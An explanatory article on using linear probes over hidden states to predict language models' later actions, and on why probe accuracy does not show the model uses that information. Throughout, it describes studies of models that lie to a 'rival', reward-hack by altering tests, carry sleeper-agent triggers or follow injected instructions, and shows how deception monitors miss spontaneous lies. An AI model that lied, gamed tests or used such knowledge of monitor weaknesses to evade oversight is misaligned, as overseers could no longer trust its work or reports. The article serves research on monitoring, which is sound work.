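# Predicting a Model's Later Actions from Its Hidden States: Information Present and Information Used

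## Hidden states, probes and the difference between present and used

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before producing each token, it computes many intermediate values called internal activations. A small classifier trained on these activations can often predict what the model will do later, such as which answer it will give, whether it will call a tool, or whether its response will be unsafe. The classifier takes little compute to run and leaves the model unchanged, so researchers have proposed using it to monitor for deception and other unwanted behaviour.

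Accurate prediction shows that the activations contain information about the coming action, but not that the model uses that information to select the action. The classifier may be detecting something that merely tends to accompany the action, and the model might act the same way without it.

### From tokens to actions

Most current language models are transformers, a design that processes text in a stack of layers. The model starts by looking up a vector (a list of numbers, typically several thousand long) for each token of its input. Every layer then adds to that vector. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The other part, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position on its own. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey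 of research on model internals, write the work of one layer as a sum:

state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

A *hidden state* is the vector for one token position after one layer. The *residual stream* is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds its output to. The hidden state after layer 20 is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of forty components, two per layer. Layer 3's output remains in that sum unless a component in between cancels it, even if no later component reads it.

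The model has an output vector u for each token in its vocabulary. The dot product of u with the final layer's hidden state is that token's score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software that runs the model picks the most probable token or samples one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

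Actions come from the same process. If the model must answer with one of two letters, its answer is whichever letter gets the higher probability. A tool call is also text. In Hugging Face's *Tool use* documentation, tools are functions that the user supplies and the model can choose to call as part of its response, and the user's code handles the output. In the format that *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) examines, a call begins with a special opening token, so the probability of that token at one position determines whether the model makes a call.

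### Linear probes and their scores

A *linear probe* is a classifier of the form

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is a hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot product w·h measures how far the hidden state lies along the direction w, b shifts the cut-off, and the sigmoid function maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The output p is the probe's estimated probability that the label is 1.

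To find w and b, a researcher runs the model on many prompts, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position, labels each one, and fits the formula by logistic regression. The model's weights stay frozen. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses this method for tool calls, taking the hidden state at the last token of each generated call and labelling it 1 if the call was wrong and 0 if it was right.

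Three scores are common. *Accuracy* is the share of cases that the probe classifies correctly. It can make a poor probe look good when one class is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are unsafe. A probe that always outputs "safe" is 95% accurate. A probe that catches 40 of the 50 unsafe responses and correctly labels 855 of the 950 safe ones is more useful, but its accuracy is only 89.5%. *Balanced accuracy*, which scikit-learn's *balanced_accuracy_score* computes, averages the share of correct classifications within each class. By this measure, the two probes score 50% and 85%. Balanced accuracy can be computed only when both classes are present. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of tool-calling models, 3,491 of 10,000 random redraws of one validation set contained only one class, so they had no balanced accuracy.

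*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. It requires no cut-off. Random guessing gives an expected value of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe ranks the cases backwards, which takes as much information as ranking them correctly.

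### Present and used

A property is *decodable* if a stated probe can predict it from hidden states better than stated baselines on held-out data. It is *used* if changing the information about it inside the model changes the action the model selects. Probe scores measure only whether a property is decodable.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use because the two have separate weights. The researcher picks the label and fits the probe's weights w. The weights of the model's later layers, which training fixed before the probe existed, determine which directions in the hidden state h affect the output. At the final layer, the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities of tokens A and B equals (u_A − u_B)·h, so h affects the choice between them only through the direction u_A − u_B. If w is perpendicular to that direction, the probe may predict some property perfectly, but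 pushing h along w will not make the model switch from A to B. The same thing can happen in earlier layers, though the path from there to the output is nonlinear and much harder to trace.

Evidence that a model uses information comes from changing something inside the model and observing the effect, which a probe score can't show. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* identified an internal feature that pushes the output toward the token that opens a tool call. The experimenters tested it on 200 held-out pairs of prompts, one asking for analysis and the other for execution. While the model processed the analysis prompt, they set the feature to the value it had on the execution prompt. The model then made a call in 37.0% of cases, compared with 6.5% when they swapped an unrelated feature.

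The early paper *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points without influencing what they measure. Alain and Bengio used each probe to test whether information about some factor is "present" in that part of an image classifier. Even in a digit-recognition network with random weights, which had learned nothing, the early layers cut the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. Alain and Bengio also pointed out that a layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer before it, yet their probes on trained networks did better with depth. A linear probe therefore measures how easily a weighted sum can extract the information.

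Language researchers began training classifiers on word vectors a year before Alain and Bengio's paper, and as this work grew, they often took a high score as a sign that the model relied on the property being probed. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested that assumption in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe for tense still scored 82.2% on the simplest encoder, compared with 82.4% when the same encoder was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Guessing would score 50%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the encoder started from random word vectors instead, the score with ordinary training data fell to about 60%.

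A year later, Belinkov (2021) asked in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, whether models use the information that probes discover. According to Belinkov, early work had largely assumed that they do. The few studies that had intervened on the representations reached different conclusions. One, from 2018, used a probe to edit hidden states and improved a model's grammar on sentences built to test subject-verb agreement. Another introduced "amnesic probing", which removes a property from the hidden states and measures the effect on performance, and found that easily decodable properties could be removed without much harm. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask the same question about agents that correctly judge an action to be impermissible but still prefer it.

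A signal that the model doesn't use can still help detect a behaviour, as long as the two stay correlated. Barez and colleagues count detection among the proper uses of probes, even though they note that a hidden state can carry "leftover" information that later layers never access. Their example is a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful policy that a trigger in the prompt activates. A simple linear detector identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, although it was fitted on data that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

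### A two-bit example

A toy model makes the difference between present and used information precise. Suppose a hidden state holds two bits: r, which is 1 when a risk is present, and a, which is 1 when the task is urgent. The model acts exactly when a = 1. In the data, risky tasks tend to be urgent, and the two bits agree 90% of the time. A probe reads only r.

| r | a | Share of cases | What the model does | What the r probe predicts |
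|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | acts | acts |
| 0 | 0 | 45% | does not act | does not act |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | does not act | acts |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | acts | does not act |

The r probe predicts the action with 90% accuracy. Its balanced accuracy is also 90% and its AUROC is 0.90, so these metrics don't reveal the problem either. Flipping r in the hidden state changes none of the actions, while flipping a changes all of them. The risk bit r is perfectly decodable and predicts behaviour well, but it plays no part in producing that behaviour. If r and a are unrelated in new data, with all four combinations equally common, the r probe's accuracy falls to chance, 50%.

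If both bits were equally easy to read, a probe trained by logistic regression would settle on a rather than r, because a predicts the action perfectly. The probe settles on r when a is not linearly readable at the chosen layer. If the bits agree in 100% of the training data, the labels do not distinguish them, and a fit that penalises large weights will spread the weight evenly over both.

Breaking the correlation is a good test of which variable a probe reads, but it cannot show that the model uses that variable. If the model had a third bit, c, that was an exact copy of a and that no later layer read, a probe on c would predict every action correctly in any dataset, yet flipping c would have no effect. Distinguishing c from a therefore requires an intervention.

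Real models' hidden states hold several such variables at once. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained separate probes on the same hidden states to predict whether a tool is needed and whether the model calls one. The call could be read from the hidden states at most layers and token positions.

The nearest real counterpart to the two-bit case is a game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026). The system prompt states a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal on ally trials and always opposite on rival trials, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be reading either. Jayabahu tested a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned in training to answer every rival falsely. The ally-trained probe, scored as a truth detector on rival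 trials, had an AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, which shows that the true bit was still readable from them. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels.

To test whether the model was also using the bit at that point, Jayabahu added the better probe's direction to the hidden states while the model ran, a technique called steering. At the strengths tried on this model, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In a Gemma model that had only been instructed to deceive rivals, the ally-trained direction, a poor guide to the truth, shifted the answers much more than the accurate one did. Steering made the same change on every trial, so these results cannot distinguish use of the bit from a general bias toward one answer. The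 accurate probe may also be reading a leftover copy of the prompt, much like c above.

### Behavioural labels and construction labels

A probe learns to predict whatever its labels record, which does not always match the name a researcher gives the probe. A *behavioural label* records what the model did, such as calling the tool, giving a false answer or producing an unsafe response. A *construction label* records how someone built the prompt, regardless of what the model then did.

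*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) provides a clear example of construction labels. Each training example pairs a factual statement with either an honest or a dishonest system prompt, and the probe learns to tell which prompt was used. The experimenters insert the response rather than having the model write it, so the training set of this "deception probe" contains no deception by the model.

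How well a detector of deceptive instructions also detects lies depends on how often the model follows its instructions. Jayabahu gives a formula for equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions. If the model lies at rate d_H under the honest instruction and d_D under the deceptive one, the labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree in a share ½[(1 − d_H) + d_D] of cases. If the model always complies, the labels are identical. If it lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 60% under the deceptive one, they agree in 77.5% of cases, so a probe that identified the instruction perfectly would detect lies with only 77.5% accuracy. Jayabahu also tested instruction-trained probes against the model's behavior under a deceptive instruction. Only two of five test splits had enough cases of both compliance and refusal, and the AUROCs on those two were 0.607 and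 0.080.

Confusing information that is present with information that is used does the most harm when nobody has told the model to deceive, which is the case monitors exist for. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) divided deceptive responses by whether the system prompt had told the model to deceive. The detector separated instructed deceptions from truthful responses almost perfectly but barely separated spontaneous ones, a failure that a single score over both kinds would have hidden.

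The same mistake can make information about the request look like information about the model's plans. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) read from hidden states which tool a request called for. In Gemma and Llama base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the readout found the right tool even though the models were poor at producing the call. The label described the request, and the hidden state contained that information whether or not the model was going to call the tool.

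## Training a probe to predict a later action

A probe for later actions needs behavioural labels, and those exist only once the model has acted. Researchers therefore save the hidden states first and find out afterwards what followed them. The procedure runs in this order:

1. Run the model on many scenarios.
2. Save every layer's hidden state at one fixed moment before the action, such as the last token of the prompt.
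3. Let the run finish.
4. Label what the model did.
5. Fit a probe for each layer on the training scenarios.
6. Choose the layer on separate validation scenarios.
7. Score the chosen probe once, on scenarios that played no part in fitting or choosing it.

### Labelling the action

The label has to come from the action, because a model's text can contradict what it does. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven models harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool for fetching the page. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the tool calls they made on these requests, so labelling from the text alone would have counted those cases as refusals. The researchers read the hidden state at the last input token and took the label from the tool call.

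The choice of negative cases matters as much. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) ran a Qwen model on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, such as emails. The agent made an unsafe call in 141 cases, met the attack but stayed safe in 99, and faced no attack in 40. A probe trained to separate the unsafe cases from all the others mostly detected whether an attack was present. It separated attacked-but-safe cases from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Among attacked cases, it predicted unsafe calls from states before the action with an AUROC of only 0.672.

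Training the same kind of probe on attacked cases alone raised that figure to 0.763, and logistic regression reached 0.853. A classifier given only the visible text did equally well. The runs had three steps, so the probe predicted the call at most two steps ahead.

### Fitting the probe and choosing a layer

A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, while an experiment may have only a few hundred labelled runs. With more dimensions than examples, some set of probe weights will almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore add a penalty on large weights and minimise

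total log loss on the training cases + (1/2C) × (sum of squared weights)

The log loss is large when the probe gives the true label a low probability. A smaller C means a stronger L2 regularisation penalty.

Jiao and Anderson (2026) illustrate the whole fitting procedure in *Agent Safety From Within*, although their labels describe completed runs rather than later actions. They rescale each dimension of the hidden state to a common spread and fit an L2-regularised logistic regression for each layer. They choose the layer and the regularisation parameter C using validation folds inside the training data, refit the chosen probe on all the training data, and evaluate it once on the test set.

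Scoring every layer on the test set and reporting the best score would inflate the result. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which contains information about the later action, and the test set has 70 cases of each class. Each layer's AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the 32 scores were independent, the best of them would average about 0.60. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their scores are correlated, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

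The test scenarios also need to be new. One prompt often produces many examples, so a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test sets. A grouped split keeps all versions of a scenario in the same set. When Sinha grouped the cases by user task, the logistic probe's AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.795.

### What the moment of reading changes

"Predicting the action" means something different at each point in a run.

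The hidden state at the end of the prompt is a fixed function of the prompt, so two runs of the same prompt have identical states there. If the model takes the action in one run but not the other, the probe will be wrong about one of them. The probe can learn only how likely a prompt is to lead to the action.

During the model's reasoning, the hidden state also reflects the text sampled so far, which may already have made one outcome much more likely. A probe may score well at this point only because that text has moved the run toward an outcome that nobody could have predicted from the prompt.

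Immediately before a tool call, the final layer's hidden state determines the probability of the token that opens the call, so applying a probe to that state is close to reading the model's output directly.

Agents that act repeatedly complicate this further, because the state before each action follows all the earlier actions. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) describes probes for an agent that types commands into a computer. Each reading is based on the original task and all previous commands and their results. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) also uses the state just before an action, with one probe for whether a tool call is required and another for how risky the next call is. A probe on such an agent may predict a harmful step well only because the previous step was also harmful.

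### Sampling puts a ceiling on accuracy

When the software samples tokens at random, one prompt can lead to different actions on different runs. Let p be the probability of an unsafe action given everything the probe can read. The best guess is whichever outcome is likelier, and it is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). Averaged over all cases, no probe can be more accurate than

ceiling = E[max(p, 1 − p)]

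where E denotes the average.

Suppose half the prompts lead to an unsafe action 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The best strategy is to guess "unsafe" for the first half and "safe" for the second, which is right in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80% of cases. Always guessing "unsafe" is right in 60%. A probe with 78% accuracy is therefore close to the best possible, having gained 18 of the 20 percentage points available above that baseline.

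AUROC also has a ceiling. In this example, 75% of the unsafe runs and 12.5% of the safe runs come from the riskier prompts. A probe that ranked the prompts perfectly by risk would have an AUROC of 0.81.

Reading the hidden state later can raise the ceiling on a probe's accuracy. Suppose that on the 30% prompts, the model's first sentence of reasoning determines whether it complies. In 30% of runs it starts planning to comply and always does, and in the other 70% it never complies. A probe that reads the state after that sentence can be right every time on these prompts, and the overall ceiling rises to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 95%. Because the outcome was still undecided at the end of the prompt, an improvement from 78% there to 93% after the first sentence would not mean that the early probe had missed a hidden plan.

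A researcher can estimate p by running the model several times from the same point, but with only a few runs, the estimated ceiling tends to be too high. If p is 0.5, the true ceiling is 50%, but estimates from eight runs average about 64% because eight runs usually split unevenly.

The other option is greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. The same prompt then gives the same action every time, so the ceiling on a probe's accuracy is 100% in principle. Sinha used greedy decoding, as did Nawal and colleagues. However, the label then describes only one path, which may not represent what the model does when its tokens are sampled.

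### Predicting answers from unfinished reasoning

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested probes on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Further training on mathematics and science had made these models more willing to answer harmful requests. Their chains of thought were a poor guide to their answers. For example, a model might note that a request was illegal and then give the instructions anyway.

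Chan and colleagues cut each chain after every sentence and had the model answer from each cut. An automatic judge labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the end of the last sentence before the cut. For the model s1.1-7B, 313 harmful prompts and chains of up to 500 tokens yielded 10,263 labelled examples. Chan and colleagues compressed each hidden state to 50 numbers using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. They then fitted a logistic regression and tested it on held-out prompts.

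They scored the probe by F1 on safe answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "safe" predictions that are right) and recall (the share of safe answers that the probe finds). The table gives the results for s1.1-7B, in percent. The last column gives the F1 from always predicting "safe", computed from the share of safe answers.

| Prompts | Linear probe | Best text monitor in the comparison | Always "safe" |
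|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 (GPT-4.1-nano) | about 43 |
| SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 (a harmfulness classifier) | about 39 |
| HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 (ModernBERT, fine-tuned for the task) | about 50 |

People did no better than the text monitors. Seven graduate students read the chains for 60 test cases. Those who had first seen 100 labelled examples scored an F1 of 52%, and those who had seen none scored 57%. The probe, trained on the same 100 examples, beat both groups and GPT-4.1.

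The probe's advantage depends partly on the metric. Chan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. By that measure, a classifier that flagged a chain if any of its paragraphs was harmful beat the probe on one of the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (61.1 to 54.2) and roughly tied with it on the other.

Chan and colleagues then used chains of up to 4,000 tokens to test whether probes could predict answers far in advance. After 30 to 40 sentences, probes predicted the answer the model would give 50 sentences later with an F1 of about 50 to 60. After five sentences or fewer, F1 for distant answers was 35 to 40. If the share of safe answers was similar to that in the shorter chains, that score is no better than always guessing "safe".

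Probes trained on complete chains were better at early prediction than probes trained specifically for it. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model's stance may be largely settled early, and that later sentences mostly elaborate on it.

The probe's F1 rose steadily with the share of the chain it had seen, from about 50 at the start to between 75 and 80 at the end. The same pattern would appear if the highest achievable F1 rose along the chain, since each sampled sentence removes some of the randomness in the answer. With only one answer for each point where the chain was cut, the data can't separate this effect from information that was present earlier but harder for the probe to read. Chan and colleagues also caution that the link between activations and answers may be correlational.

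### Before the answer and after a safe opening

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, moved the reading back to the last token of the prompt. Their system, SafeSwitch, uses small neural networks instead of linear probes, and splits the prediction in two:

P(unsafe response) = P(harmful request) × P(model complies, given a harmful request)

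On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes did best on the last few layers, where the combined prediction had an F1 above 85%. A single network trained to directly predict the unsafe response scored at least four points lower.

F1 rose above 90% when Han and colleagues let the model write three tokens before reading its hidden states. The compliance network improved, but the network that judged the request got much worse, so the final system judges the request from hidden states read before the first token. Refusals often begin with a stock phrase, so after three tokens the compliance network may be detecting a refusal that has already started. The result above 85% doesn't have this problem, because the model had written nothing when its hidden states were read.

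Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a more direct test of anticipation. The probe is a small attention network that reads three layers of the model Ling-3.0-flash. The researchers assembled 500 pairs of a request and the opening of a response that was safe up to that point. They recorded the probe's score at the end of each opening, then sampled eight continuations of each and had a separate judge model label every continuation.

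About 2% of continuations were unsafe where the probe's score was lowest and 43% where it was highest, compared with an average of 12%. The researchers sampled each opening eight times, so they could compare the score with an estimate of p instead of a single outcome.

Measuring accuracy would not have revealed this result, because most continuations were safe even in the highest-scoring group. The best guess for every group was therefore "safe", which was right 88% of the time with or without the probe.

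The researchers argue that the probe can't merely be reacting to harmful content that has already appeared, since every opening was safe. But the hidden state also reflects the request, and not all requests were safe, since 350 of the 500 pairs came from unsafe examples and 150 from safe ones. A probe that only distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones would therefore show some of the same trend.

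A second experiment reduces this worry. The researchers chose 16 openings from which three to five of the eight continuations had been unsafe, so either outcome was plausible for each. They sampled 24 different 64-token extensions of each opening, scored them with the probe, and completed each one eight times. About 76% of the completions were unsafe. Discarding the half of the extensions with the highest scores reduced this to 53%, as low as discarding the half whose completions were most often unsafe. But some extensions may already have contained unsafe text when the probe scored them, so the probe may have been partly detecting unsafe text rather than predicting it.

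### Labels from actual reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a good grade without doing the task, for example by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B tried to solve programming problems in up to three turns. The runs were sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which leaves the output fairly random. The model could edit the tests in one version of the task and only read them in the other.

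The system prompts permitted shortcuts. Under a neutral prompt, only 0.9% of 4,000 runs contained one. The labels still reflect behaviour, because a judge model checked the final files for altered tests, hard-coded outputs and similar tricks. Within each version, runs with and without shortcuts had the same system prompt, so a probe couldn't separate them by recognising the instructions.

Jiang and colleagues compared two definitions of the label. One counts any attempted shortcut, and the other counts only shortcuts whose code passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained on attempts detected attempts with AUROCs between 0.962 and 0.998. Detectors trained on successes detected attempts with AUROCs between 0.133 and 0.650, and most ranked attempts below honest work. This is probably because most attempts failed. The test set for these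 problems had 2,478 attempts and only 333 successes, so the stricter definition gave most shortcuts the same label as honest code.

Jiang and colleagues trained their probes on 375 problems and tested them on 315 others. They computed the AUROC separately within each test problem and averaged the results, so a probe could not raise its score by recognising on which problems cheating was more likely. Their main probe scores every token in the model's last turn and averages the eight highest scores. It reached an AUROC of 0.987 on completed turns.

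By the end of the turn the model has already written the shortcut, so the probe may be detecting it rather than predicting it. Jiang and colleagues also applied the probe to unfinished turns. The AUROC was 0.949 at 75% of the turn's length and, on problems with read-only tests, 0.716 at 25%. These cut-offs are fractions of the finished turn and don't show whether the model had already begun the shortcut. Jiang and colleagues state that the results do not establish detection before the action. To establish it, they would have to mark where each shortcut starts and use only states from before that point.

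### Two labels from the same hidden states

Each probe described so far targets one outcome. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* uses two probes, one for whether the model needs a tool and one for whether it calls one. The labels for the two probes should agree but often don't.

The experimenters determined separately for each model which questions required a tool. Each model answered every question ten times without tools, with sampling, and they counted a tool as needed if at least one answer was wrong. They then offered the model the tool, a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems or a search engine for 817 factual questions, and used greedy decoding to see whether the model called it. The models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they needed in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic cases and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones, depending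 on the model.

The table breaks down the arithmetic results, with call rates computed from the experimenters' counts.

| Model | Tool needed | Calls when needed | Calls when not needed | Need and action disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 75.8% | 44.6% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.9% | 30.3% | 15.2% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6% | 25.8% | 14.1% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.1% | 25.2% | 31.3% | 54.0% |

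Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator slightly less often when it needed it than when it didn't. Qwen3-8B called it too often instead, making 1,526 unnecessary calls and missing only 140 necessary ones.

Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of need. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten tries, so chance largely determines the label for such a problem. Averaged over the four models, the share of arithmetic problems counted as needing a tool rose from 26.2% with five tries to 34.7% with fifteen.

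Probes could also decode need, though less easily than the call. On Llama-3.1-70B, the experimenters measured the share of layer and token-position combinations where a probe's predictions had a correlation of at least 0.4 with the true labels. For the call, the share was 99% on arithmetic and 90% on factual questions. For need, it was 86% and 40%. Need may have been easier to decode on arithmetic because problems that need a calculator tend to look harder, with longer expressions and larger numbers.

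The experimenters compared the directions of the two probes by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The directions partly aligned in some middle layers of the Qwen models. At the last token and final layer, which determine the next token, they were almost perpendicular, with similarities in the 70B model of −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on factual questions. In most cases of disagreement, the need probe was right and the action went the other way. The experimenters conclude that models often recognise that they need a tool but fail to act on it.

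That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The table shows that need and calling are only weakly related in these models' behaviour, so we would expect accurate probes for the two to point in different directions whatever the mechanism. The need probe is right more often than the model's action, but the experimenters trained it to match the true need. Its accuracy shows that need is decodable, but not that the probe's output is the model's own belief. A probe for whether a problem contains a multiplication sign could also be accurate and disagree with the model's calls.

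As a remedy, the experimenters used software that forced a tool call when the need probe predicted need and blocked the call otherwise. On held-out arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B's disagreement rate fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. Much of that gain required no probe, since Qwen3-8B needed the calculator for only about 14.5% of problems and blocking every call would have cut the rate to about that level. Llama-3.1-8B's gain, from 37.8% to 14.8%, is more impressive because it needed the calculator for about 41% of problems. In both cases, software outside the model acted on the probe's prediction, so the improvement doesn't show whether the model's own layers use the information.

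When the experimenters pushed hidden states along the call direction, they corrected at least 94.5% of the mistaken decisions on arithmetic in the two models they tested. They didn't try this with the need direction because, they argued, no output faithfully shows what the model believes about its needs. But they could have tested whether pushing along the need direction changes the model's calls, which are observable.

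## Why probe accuracy can peak in early layers

Fitting one probe per layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. The curve can peak in the first few layers even if the model has not chosen its action by that point. This can happen for several reasons, most of which stem from the fact that the prompt's tokens, before the model processes them, already contain all the information a probe could extract from any layer.

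### Information and usable information

With greedy decoding, a prompt always leads to the same action unless something new, such as a tool's output, enters the run before the action. The sequence of token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up before its first layer, identifies the prompt exactly. It therefore contains all the information there is about the action.

Later layers cannot add to it. The *data processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, states that for any function g

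I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Each layer computes its states only from the states of all tokens after the previous layer, so its states can't contain more information about the action than those earlier states do. Information here means mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Sampling makes the action partly random, but the limit still holds because no layer has access to random draws that happen later.

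In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the theorem to BERT, an early language model. They assumed that no two inputs produce exactly the same hidden states, which is a mild assumption because the states are long lists of real numbers. One could then in principle recover the sentence from the states at any layer, so the layers lose no information either. For any given label, the hidden states therefore contain the same number of bits of information at every layer.

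Information can grow from layer to layer at a single position, though, and a probe usually reads only one. The embedding of the last token depends on that token alone. Attention then brings in information from earlier positions, and after a few layers the last position may hold information about the whole prompt. This doesn't violate the inequality, because each state at the last position is a function of the previous layer's states at all positions.

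Processing can also change how easily a probe extracts the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this measurable. Choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The *usable information* that X carries about Y is

(lowest average log loss in V without X) − (lowest average log loss in V with X)

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, computation can increase V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power can learn as much from the encrypted text as from the plain text, but a reader who can't break the cipher learns almost nothing until someone decrypts it.

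The amount of information a linear probe can use may rise or fall between layers. Suppose a model acts when exactly one of two flags in the prompt is set, and all four combinations are equally common. Together, the flags determine the action, so they carry one bit of information about it. But the best logistic regression on the flags assigns every case a probability of 0.5, so the linearly usable information is zero. If a layer computes whether the flags differ and writes the result along a separate direction, the linearly usable information rises to one bit. Later layers can make the result hard to read again by adding other information along that direction.

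Pimentel and colleagues trained neural-network probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from either BERT's states or fastText vectors, which represent a word identically in every context. The theorem implies that BERT's states can't be worse, but in six languages the estimated information was slightly lower for BERT, by up to 4.2% of the total (in Turkish). Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data. A probe on a language model's first layers can beat one on its last layers in the same way, if the label depends mostly on which words are present.

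### Words that go with the outcome

Labels for later actions often correlate with particular words in the prompt. If prompts that lead to unsafe actions mention passwords more often than other prompts, a probe can score well by detecting the word "password", and early layers contain enough information for that.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how well word-level cues work for the related task of telling malicious prompts from harmless ones. They trained probes on one malicious and one harmless dataset, then tested them on held-out prompts from both datasets and on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests absent from the training data. The table gives percent accuracy on the held-out prompts before the slash and on AdvBench after it. "First" means the first layer after the embedding.

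| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.2 / 24.0 | 99.7 / 38.4 | 99.6 / 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.9 / 23.3 | 99.6 / 31.7 | 99.5 / 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1 / 32.5 | 99.9 / 46.0 | 99.6 / 43.4 |

On familiar data, the probe on the first layer came within six points of the best score. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did about as well, mostly scoring above 95%. All the AdvBench requests are harmful, so accuracy on them is the share that the probe flagged, and a different cut-off might have raised it. Even so, the first layer did worst on new data in every model.

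The problem also affected deeper layers. Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes on the last layer still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten requests as harmful. When they also changed the phrasing, the probes classified most of the requests correctly.

These labels describe the prompts rather than the model's later actions. Labels that record behaviour have the same weakness when the behaviour can be predicted from the type of request, as it can for a model that refuses most openly harmful prompts.

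*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) supports the same conclusion for attacks hidden in tool outputs. Across six models, the earliest layers generally transferred worst to new applications. In Qwen3.5, however, early layers transferred best, scoring 0.08 AUROC higher than the middle layer. An early peak can therefore persist in a new setting, and is not always a sign of overfitting to one dataset's vocabulary.

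### Word identity fades with depth

A word's dictionary form (*walk* for *walked*) is also easiest to predict from early layers. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear classifiers to predict this form from the hidden state at the word in 25 models. In English, accuracy started between 0.8 and 1.0 and declined with depth, most steeply in BERT-like models and least in large generative ones. The largest drop was in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25. For grammatical features such as tense and number, however, accuracy in English stayed at about 0.9 or higher at every depth.

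Li and Subramani also gave each word form a random label and trained the same classifiers on those labels. They call the gap between accuracy on real and random labels *selectivity*. For dictionary forms, selectivity was close to zero, meaning the classifiers learned the random labels about as well as the real ones. Where word identity is this easy to read, a probe for later actions can also learn any accidental association between a word and the outcome.

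The decline is not always steady. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recover the input token from the state at its position, in models that included Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around mid-depth, partly recovered, then fell again near the output. If a probe's accuracy at predicting later actions peaks early, dips in the middle and has a smaller late rise, that pattern could therefore come entirely from vocabulary.

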